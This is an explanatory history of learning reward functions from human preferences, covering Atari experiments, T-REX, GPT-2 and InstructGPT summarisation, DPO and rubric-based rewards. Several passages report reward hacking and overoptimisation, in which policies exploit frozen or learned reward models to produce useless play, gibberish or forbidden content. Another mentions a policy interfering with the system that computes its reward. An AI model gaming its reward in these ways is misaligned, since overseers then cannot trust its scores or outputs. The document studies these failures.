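Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the ensemble of predictors, because choosing clips by the predictors' disagreement had worked no better than choosing them at random, and training several predictors slowed down the updates.

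### Exploiting a frozen reward model

In the same paper, Ibarz and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what happens when human feedback stops. They took the reward model from a successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the reward model had already finished learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

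These reward models had worked well with the policies they were trained alongside. The new policy took a different route through the game and reached situations in which the model gave high rewards for useless behaviour. In the original runs, such behaviour would soon have appeared in clips, and the annotator would have marked it down. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, and it resembles the overoptimisation later measured in language models.

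Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that feedback during training effectively prevents it in Atari games. Even with continuing feedback, however, they saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the answers contained many errors. This approach also depends on the judges being able to recognise bad behaviour in a 1.7-second clip.

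### Learning from ranked failures

Asking people questions throughout training requires them to be available until it ends. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposed T-REX, which needs people only at the start. T-REX learns a reward function from a set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best, then uses it to train a policy with the aim of outperforming the best of them.

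T-REX works in three steps:

1. Pick two demonstrations at random and cut a piece of the same length from each. Label the piece from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
2. Train a neural network on thousands of such pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula with summed rewards.
3. Freeze the network and use it as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Twelve ranked demonstrations give only 66 pairs, but cutting them into pieces gives thousands of training examples. Some of these examples will be mislabeled, because a piece of a higher-ranked demonstration can be worse than a piece of a lower-ranked one.

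The ranking also rules out Ng and Russell's trivial solution, a reward of zero everywhere. That reward gives every pair a probability of 0.5, so any reward that gets the order right fits better.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from programs at early stages of training. They first ranked the demonstrations by true score. In a second test, six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each pair of demonstrations, and the majority decided which was better.

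| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

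T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. Abbeel and Ng's earlier guarantee was only that the learner would come close to the expert. However, T-REX's scores are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were very weak. The best Seaquest demonstration scored 600, while the expert in Ibarz and colleagues' study averaged more than 74,000.

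Outscoring the demonstrations doesn't prove that T-REX had learned the goal. In Q*bert, its learned reward was a poor measure of play much better than the demonstrations, yet its score was the most impressive of any game. The policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the network learned to assign higher reward to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies two years earlier.

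T-REX assumes that if good demonstrations have more of some feature than bad ones, even more of it would be better. Suppose someone ranks bicycle rides at 10, 15 and 20 kilometres an hour and prefers the faster ones. T-REX may infer that 40 would be better still, although the person might be frightened above 25. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on games and running robots, where a higher score or speed is always better, so their tests could hardly expose this problem.

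T-REX's frozen reward contradicts the earlier findings less than it seems to. Its demonstrations covered several stages of learning, not just a beginner's play, so the network's training data included some progress. Even so, T-REX scored nothing in Hero, where a frozen model had failed before. With demonstrations by human novices, it also scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Frozen rewards seem least reliable in games that combine exploration with several objectives.

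### The reward modelling agenda

In games, anyone can see whether a player has lost a life. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how the approach, which they called reward modelling, could extend to work that people can't easily judge, such as designing a computer chip's machine code or running a company's network. Their goal was to make machines behave as their users intend.

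Leike and colleagues' proposal assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a reader can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as finding it. In those cases they suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to come up with.

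Reading a whole novel to give one piece of feedback is still very slow. They therefore proposed recursive reward modelling, in which machines trained on easier tasks help the user judge harder ones. For the novel, the user would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which is work the user can judge directly. The user would then use the assistants' reports to judge drafts from the machine that writes novels. A machine trained in this way could in turn help evaluate something harder.

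The scheme requires each assistant's task to be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and the assistants together must cover everything that matters. If none of them reports on whether the plot makes sense, training won't reward the writing machine for a coherent plot. Errors might also build up from stage to stage. If each stage had a 95 per cent chance of preserving the user's intentions, and later stages never corrected a failure, five stages would preserve them only 77 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues hoped to make the process correct itself, for instance by training machines to look for one another's mistakes, but they had no experiment showing that this works.

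They listed five obstacles, any of which could defeat the plan:

1. Learning the right reward may take more feedback than anyone can afford. (Later methods for control tasks, such as PEBBLE and SURF, which *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites, get by with fewer answers by reusing old experience with updated rewards and by learning from unlabelled clips.)
2. The reward model has to be accurate in situations the policy has not yet reached, but it learns from situations the policy has already reached.
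3. The policy may exploit errors in the reward model or interfere with the system that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues called the first of these possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.
4. Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. Feedback after the event comes too late.
5. Even with a correct reward, training may fail to find a policy that does well by it.

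Feedback during training helps with the first three problems, as the Atari experiments suggest, but not with the fourth. For the fourth, the paper suggested collecting feedback on imagined situations and using a separate model to block dangerous actions.

Leike and colleagues said they did not guarantee success. They limited the problem to one machine and one user, and set aside the questions of whose preferences a machine should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. Yet the experiments they built on had trained a single reward model on answers from several contractors. Christiano and colleagues had suspected that inconsistency between contractors was one reason people's answers sometimes worked less well than synthetic ones.

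## The first reward models for language, 2019 to 2021

Atari games keep score, so Ibarz and his colleagues could check a learned reward against the true one, but summaries and translations have no such score. Researchers usually graded summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so a good summary in different words can score badly. In the late 2010s, several groups tried training language models on people's judgments instead.

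### Translations, news and conversations

One early attempt used 148,000 ratings, of one to five stars, that online shoppers had given to machine translations of about 70,000 product titles. Training on these ratings gave disappointing results, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler therefore studied how to collect reliable ratings of translations and how well a model could learn to predict them.

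In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Florian Böhm and his colleagues fitted a reward model to people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained a program to maximise the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that people preferred this program's summaries to those of a program trained to maximise ROUGE.

Natasha Jaques and her colleagues applied a KL penalty to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The penalty lowers a program's reward as it moves away from the language model it started as. Jaques had already used the idea in 2017, with rewards based on music theory. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adopted the penalty from her and combined it with a reward model in the style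 of Christiano and colleagues.

### Choosing the best of four

Ziegler and his colleagues at OpenAI started with a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. It had learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web, so it could already write fluent English. Training only had to adjust this existing skill, whereas Christiano's simulated robots had to learn to move from scratch.

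The team set the model four tasks. In the two style tasks, it continued a book excerpt, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical detail in the other. In the other two, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), so the posts came with human-written summaries.

A labeller read a text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. Reading the text takes time, and choosing from four options yields more than one comparison per reading. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed.

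The reward model r gives each output a score. Its loss is

loss = −ln( e^r_b / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄) )

where r_b is the score of the output that the labeller chose. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign.) The fraction is McFadden's logit formula with four options. If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the first output has a probability of 0.53. The loss is 0.63 if the labeller picks the first output and 2.63 if they pick the last.

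The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced one number instead of predicting a token. Because the network already contained a great deal of information about language, nobody had to list the features of a good summary by hand, as Akrour's group had done for robots.

The team then trained another copy of GPT-2, the policy, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each token was an action, and the reward model scored the finished text. A training run used 2 million generated texts, while people judged at most 60,000 sets of four.

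### The KL penalty

A reward model is reliable only for texts similar to those that people have judged. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a classifier of positive and negative product reviews. When they trained GPT-2 to maximise the classifier's score without a penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" for every excerpt. The classifier gave this gibberish a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. An extra reward for varied output didn't help.

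With the penalty, the reward for an output becomes

R = r − β ln(π / ρ)

Here π is the policy's probability for the output, ρ is the original model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 20 times as probable, the penalty is β ln 20, or about 3β. That is 0.3 for news summaries, where the team set β to 0.1, and 0.09 for Reddit summaries, where they set it to 0.03.

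The average of ln(π / ρ) over the policy's outputs is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero if the policy is the same as the original model, and grows as the two move apart. One can also work out the best possible policy for a given β:

π is proportional to ρ × e^(r/β)

This formula resembles Ziebart's for taxi routes, except that it also uses the original model's probabilities. A later method, direct preference optimisation, starts from this formula. In an invented example, the original model writes a cheerful continuation 10 per cent of the time and a neutral one otherwise. A cheerful continuation has a reward of 1 and a neutral one 0.

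| β | Cheerful continuations under the best policy | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |

A lower β lets the policy earn more reward by moving further from the original model. In the style tasks, the team automatically adjusted β during training to aim for a KL of 10 for cheerfulness and 6 for description. The penalty also had to keep the stories coherent in these tasks, because the labellers judged only style.

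### Results by task

The style tasks needed little data. With 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Another 15,000 choices brought almost no improvement. Results were also similar whether people judged only the original model's outputs or kept judging new ones during training. The team suggested that a language model can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

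The summarisers were trained on up to 60,000 choices by human labellers, most of them made while the policy was training. The table shows how often a majority of three labellers preferred the resulting model's summary to the alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Same method, but judging only the original model's outputs | 64% | 65% |
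| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Some of these numbers are noisy. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 choices lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60 per cent of cases, though there is no obvious reason why more data should hurt. But noise can't explain the last two rows, in which the model easily beat the human writers yet lost to a program that copied the opening sentences.

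### Why the summarisers copied

The trained models also mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news. The Reddit model's summaries started with the first three words of the post 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time if the post opened with a word such as "hello" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the model may not have learned to skip them from the labellers.

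The model may have learned to copy because copying is an easy way to be accurate. Labellers had instructions to penalise false statements and redundancy, but none about copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before fine-tuning, and those summaries were accurate, so people chose them and the reward model learned to favour them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries for each task, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while the model that imitated human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19.

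This doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to what people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to tell that a summary is accurate. In a sample of Reddit tasks, two researchers chose the same summary 61 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. (The main text gives 46 per cent for researchers and labellers, which an appendix gives for pairs of labellers.)

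The 96 per cent preference over human summaries is weak evidence of quality because the team used the same labelling company for training and evaluation, so any shortcut the labellers took would have affected both. The copying model had probably learned what the labellers were rewarding, which is what the method was designed to achieve.

### The reversed sign

While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language.

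For the cheerfulness task, labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop a production line.

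In this case the labellers' judgments were sound, and the reward model had learned them well enough to identify the worst possible text. The error arose in using its scores to train the policy, so accuracy tests of the reward model alone would not have revealed it.

### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included several of the same people, changed the procedure in ways that addressed most of these problems.

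| 2019 | Problem | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers chose the best of four | Each option could have a different fault, which made consistent choices hard | Labellers chose the better of two |
| Most summary labels came in during training | The team often found out about poor labelling too late, and one bug could break the whole process | Labellers judged large batches, and the team retrained the models between batches |
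| An outside company controlled quality | Labellers and researchers disagreed about what made a good summary | Researchers trained and monitored the labellers |
| The main models started from GPT-2 itself | They copied whole sentences | The policy started from a model trained on human-written summaries |
| The team trained on news and Reddit | Copying the opening of a news article was hard to beat | The team trained only on Reddit |

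Ziegler and colleagues had already tried starting from a model trained on human-written summaries. It copied far less, but it was accurate on only 11 of 30 Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues used much larger models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, which presumably paraphrased better. The larger model shared slightly less of its wording with the posts after training than before.

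The new team trained and managed its labellers carefully. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which reduced the temptation to take shortcuts. New labellers completed paid training, where they sometimes learned right after a comparison which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, to expose unclear wording. They could ask questions in a chat room or talk to the researchers by video. The team dismissed the weakest performers.

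In one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues had defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", so the high agreement shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' standards. The team thought it acceptable to rely on its own standards for summaries, but probably not for tasks on which people disagree about what is good. For those tasks, it wanted people from the affected groups to help define good behaviour and to work as labellers.

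### Better than the people who wrote the posts

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) fitted a reward model to 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, using the pairwise logistic loss that RankNet had used to rank web pages. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward model to those written by Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, was preferred to them 43 per cent of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained with the reward model, the figure was about 70 per cent.

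Part of this advantage came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit, and longer summaries can include more of the post. After a statistical correction for length, the larger model still won about 65 per cent of the time. Labellers also rated 45 per cent of its summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 23 per cent of the Reddit users' summaries.

This is much better evidence than in 2019, because the researchers had checked that they agreed with the labellers' judgments. It shows that learning from comparisons can improve on imitating summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly. But labellers spent thousands of hours making the comparisons, and the team did not test whether a model would do as well by imitating summaries that labellers had spent the same amount of time writing.

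The models also did well on news articles, although they had learned from comparisons of Reddit summaries. Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitating Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, trained on Reddit comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitating news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
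| Human-written news summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

Labellers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the "human summary", even though they now had close supervision. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases where the difference was especially large and found the labellers' reasons sensible. The "human summaries" were highlights from news sites. In 13 cases they left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. The 2019 labellers may therefore have had better reasons for some of their choices than Ziegler and colleagues thought.

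### Overoptimisation

Working in batches meant that each policy trained against a frozen reward model, and Ibarz and colleagues had seen policies exploit frozen reward models in Atari games. The KL penalty had to partly replace the continuous feedback that had limited this exploitation in Atari. To find out how far a policy could safely optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model with different values of β, the penalty's coefficient, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

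At first, more optimisation against the reward model gave better summaries. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. This effect, called overoptimisation, eventually became strong enough that summaries with higher scores were worse.

The policy reached a KL of 3.8 with β set to 0.10, and 19 with β set to 0.05. The team used 0.05 for its final models, which were trained against a newer reward model and had a KL of 14 to 18. One heavily overoptimised policy had a KL of 250. A Reddit user's own summary of his post said that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. This policy's summary of the post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of another post, about an employee who watched Netflix all day, repeated "stubbornly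 postponees" and several other odd phrases from the gymnastics summary. The rough subject of each post was still recognisable.

A simple model explains part of the effect. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting outputs with high scores then raises quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score. The rest of the gain is error, so the score overstates the improvement. Quality falls only if the policy produces texts on which the errors are much larger or more systematic, such as sentences unlike any the labellers had seen.

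The researchers found some of these weaknesses by testing the reward models directly. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the larger model scored the correct version higher 97 per cent of the time. But when someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only about 63 to 66 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time. It also barely distinguished between a post's title and the same title written twice. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts by people who were just telling an embarrassing story.

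ROUGE had the same problem to a greater degree. The team tested it with best-of-N, a simpler form of optimisation that generates N summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the summaries chosen using ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen using the reward models, and at a much lower quality. A learned reward was still the better target, provided that the researchers stopped optimising in time, and they could only find the right point by asking people to judge the summaries again.

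### Books, web pages and assistants

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute, but would need many hours to read a novel and judge its summary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. Labellers could judge most steps without reading the book, much as Leike and colleagues had proposed with recursive reward modelling. The model produced sensible summaries of whole books, but only about 5 per cent matched the quality of human-written ones.

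Later that year, OpenAI's WebGPT answered questions by searching the web and quoting the pages it found. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate people using a text-based browser. The best version then used best-of-N sampling, which picks the answer a reward model scores highest, instead of reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time.

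Both systems still had a single kind of task. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the company Anthropic took a broader view in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and found that models trained on ranked examples could judge quality much better than models trained only to imitate good ones. (Anthropic later replaced some human comparisons with feedback written by a language model.)

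### InstructGPT and the name RLHF

The method was several years old before it had a settled name. Christiano and colleagues wrote of learning from human preferences, and Ziegler and colleagues wrote of reward learning. The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" was in use by November 2020, when it appeared in the title of *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the abbreviation RLHF and also applied it to the experiments of 2017 and 2020.

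Their system, InstructGPT, was meant for whatever people might ask of a language model. Most of the requests came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Almost half asked the model to write something, such as a story, and only 4 per cent asked for a summary. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it had tested for their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful text. Training had three stages:

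1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations.
2. For about 33,000 requests, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
3. The model from stage 1 answered about 31,000 requests, and PPO trained it to earn a higher reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from that model.

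Researchers returned to showing several answers at a time because it let labellers produce comparisons much faster. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking at once.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training.

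Labellers preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT to the same-sized model from stage 1 about 73 per cent of the time, which is a fairer test of the reward model because the stage 1 model had already learned from the demonstrations. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise or giving a long, hedging answer to an easy question.

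Ouyang and colleagues wrote that training aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with "any broader notion of 'human values'". Labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so even this group had no single standard. Labellers who had not contributed to the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The model therefore did not please only its own trainers, but both groups of labellers came from the same two hiring services, so the result is limited evidence about anyone else.

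The labellers also had to infer what customers wanted from their written requests. They skipped requests that were too unclear, but could still misread others. When they labelled training data for the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

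## Which early ideas persisted, returned or were dropped

The task of comparing two items barely changed between 1927, when Thurstone's students underlined the worse of two crimes, and 2020, when OpenAI's labellers picked the better of two summaries. In between, researchers also asked people to evaluate gambles and trade-offs, demonstrate tasks and give praise, and they used the responses for very different purposes.

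| Case | What people did | Fitted model | Use | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes, 1927 | Chose the worse of two offences | Distances on a normal curve | Measuring opinion | Predicting the same votes from the scale |
| Woodward-Clyde, 1975 | Answered trade-off questions and standard gambles | Multiattribute utility function | Discussing company policy | Contradictory answers, which the client resolved |
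| Courtyard by Marriott, 1980s | Rated features and whole hotels | Sum of part-worths | Designing a hotel chain | Test markets |
| Prenatal testing, 2000 | Compared outcomes with gambles | Distribution over utility functions | Recommending a test | Comparison with full interviews |
| Driving and helicopters, 2004–2010 | Demonstrated | Weighted features, later an intended trajectory | Training a controller | Bad flights |
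| Taxi drivers, 2008 | Drove as usual | Exponential distribution over routes | Predicting routes | Trips kept back for testing |
| Praise and rankings, 2000–2012 | Praised, scolded or compared | Predicted approval, a policy or a utility | Training small programs | Task scores and changes in feedback |
| Atari and simulated robots, 2017 | Chose the better of two clips | Neural network with the Bradley–Terry formula | Training a policy | Game scores and videos |
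| Summaries, 2019–2020 | Chose the best of four, later the better of two | Neural network with a logistic loss | Training a language model | People reading new summaries |

The way researchers checked their models changed the most. At Woodward-Clyde, the people who answered the questions also reviewed and revised the fitted function. Later researchers mostly tested their models against stored data or a known score, or asked people what they thought of the resulting behaviour.

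### Borrowing and reinvention

A shared formula doesn't show that one group learned from another. Zermelo's model of chess is identical to Bradley and Terry's model, yet they probably hadn't read him. Citations and shared authors are better evidence:

| Possible line of descent | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Thurstone and Luce to McFadden, then to choice-based conjoint analysis | Borrowing. McFadden drew on both psychologists, and marketing researchers adopted his model. |
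| McFadden to the taxi model | Reinvention. The 2008 paper cites neither McFadden nor Luce. |
| Abbeel and Ng to the taxi model | Borrowing. Ziebart's team kept the requirement that feature totals match. |
| Rust to inverse reinforcement learning | Acknowledged precedent. Russell cited Rust, but he and Ng developed a different method. |
| Akrour and Wilson to Christiano | Borrowing. Christiano's team said so. |
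| Christiano to Ziegler, then to InstructGPT | Borrowing, partly by the same people. |
| Inverse reinforcement learning to RLHF | Close kinship but little sign of borrowing. |

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF much further back, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh a good or evil by its probability. Their timeline distinguishes the continuous development of a technique from looser conceptual links. Utility theory seems to be a conceptual link, because fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't require von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that RLHF nevertheless relies on their theorem to justify a single score, although real preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be circular. The theorem becomes relevant when developers train a model to maximise its average score, because this treats the scores as utilities under risk.

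RLHF draws more directly on control theory and reinforcement learning, since it uses their optimisation methods. Lambert points out that the guarantees for those methods assume a fixed, known reward, which a learned reward model doesn't provide.

### Direct preference optimisation

The logistic comparison and the single score have persisted through all the changes in RLHF. Even direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the separate reward model, keeps both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the best possible policy under a KL penalty:

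π = ρ × e^(r/β) / Z

As before, π and ρ are the policy's and the original model's probabilities for an answer, r is its reward, and β sets the penalty. Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a question sum to 1. Computing it is expensive because there are so many possible answers. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r = β ln(π / ρ) + β ln Z

Two answers to the same question have the same Z, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards:

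r(A) − r(B) = β ln(π(A) / ρ(A)) − β ln(π(B) / ρ(B))

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this difference, and training minimises the usual logistic loss. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a person prefers A to B. Before training, π equals ρ for both answers, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.69. The predicted probability rises to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41.

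DPO also keeps the exponential form of the taxi model, and Z cancels for the same reason as it does between two routes with the same start and destination. The size of each update depends on the gap between the actual choice and the predicted probability, as in Elo's rule. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could make the language model degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested its method, DPO, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a model trained with PPO and a reward model. In direct comparisons between the two, people chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36 per cent for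 DPO and 26 per cent for PPO.

These results show that a simpler procedure can work as well on modestly sized models, but they don't make reward models obsolete. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while a reward model can score new answers as the policy changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected new choices during training and couldn't get a version without a reward model to perform as well as the version that had one.

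### The inverse problem inside DPO

Solving for r shows which reward makes a given policy optimal, which is a version of the question Kalman asked. Ng and Russell found that a huge range of rewards could do this, including a reward of zero everywhere. The KL penalty rules out most of them because, with the penalty, the optimal policy gives every answer a definite probability.

Take a model that originally writes cheerful continuations 10 per cent of the time and does so 45 per cent of the time after optimal training with β = 0.5. The reward for cheerfulness must have exceeded the reward for a neutral tone by

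0.5 × ln(0.45 / 0.10) − 0.5 × ln(0.55 / 0.90) = 1.0

The calculation recovers the reward except for a constant for each question, which comparisons between answers to the same question couldn't reveal either. It assumes that training reached the optimum, and it requires knowing the original model and β, whereas an observer of taxi drivers has no such information.

Inverse reinforcement learning from people's own behaviour has been revived much less in work on language models. Lambert and colleagues called for more work on scaling it to open-ended conversation, but Lambert's lecture still describes it as "oddly absent" from RLHF practice. One obstacle may be that a chatbot's designers usually want it to write better answers than the people it learns from.

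### Rubrics and the return of attributes

Neural networks let researchers stop listing attributes by hand, but by 2025 some had returned to lists. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers, to reward answers to medical and scientific questions. They present this method as an extension of the checklists in evaluation benchmarks, so its resemblance to Keeney's attributes is not evidence that it came from his work.

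Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. Another language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

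In another version, the judge reads the rubric but gives the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Its relative gains over training on ratings without a rubric were up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain is less convincing because the same model served as the judge in both training and evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums gave more control but could be "brittle".

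Keeney's criticism of Woodward-Clyde's first list helps to explain why. He objected to weights that the committee had set without considering how much each attribute could vary. A label such as "optional" has the same problem because it doesn't show how much meeting the criterion improves an answer. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has one essential criterion, telling the person to call an ambulance, and four optional ones about background and tone. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 / 2.2 = 0.45, while one that misses it but meets the other four scores 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation and considers grouping criteria so that an answer must meet all the criteria in a group to earn its points.

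Ranges matter even more when the judge gives graded scores. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a judge's average score for answers that meet a criterion and for answers that don't. If two criteria have equal weights but gaps of 20 and 5, the first has four times as much influence on the total. With one judge, the gaps averaged 22 points and had a standard deviation of about 9.

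Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting extreme scores than by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gap between good and bad answers. Rescaling, with the gaps measured using the correct labels, reduced the share of groups of answers that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent on one dataset and from 14.87 to 12.39 per cent on another. Where the judge barely separates good answers from bad ones, dividing by the small gap also magnifies its errors.

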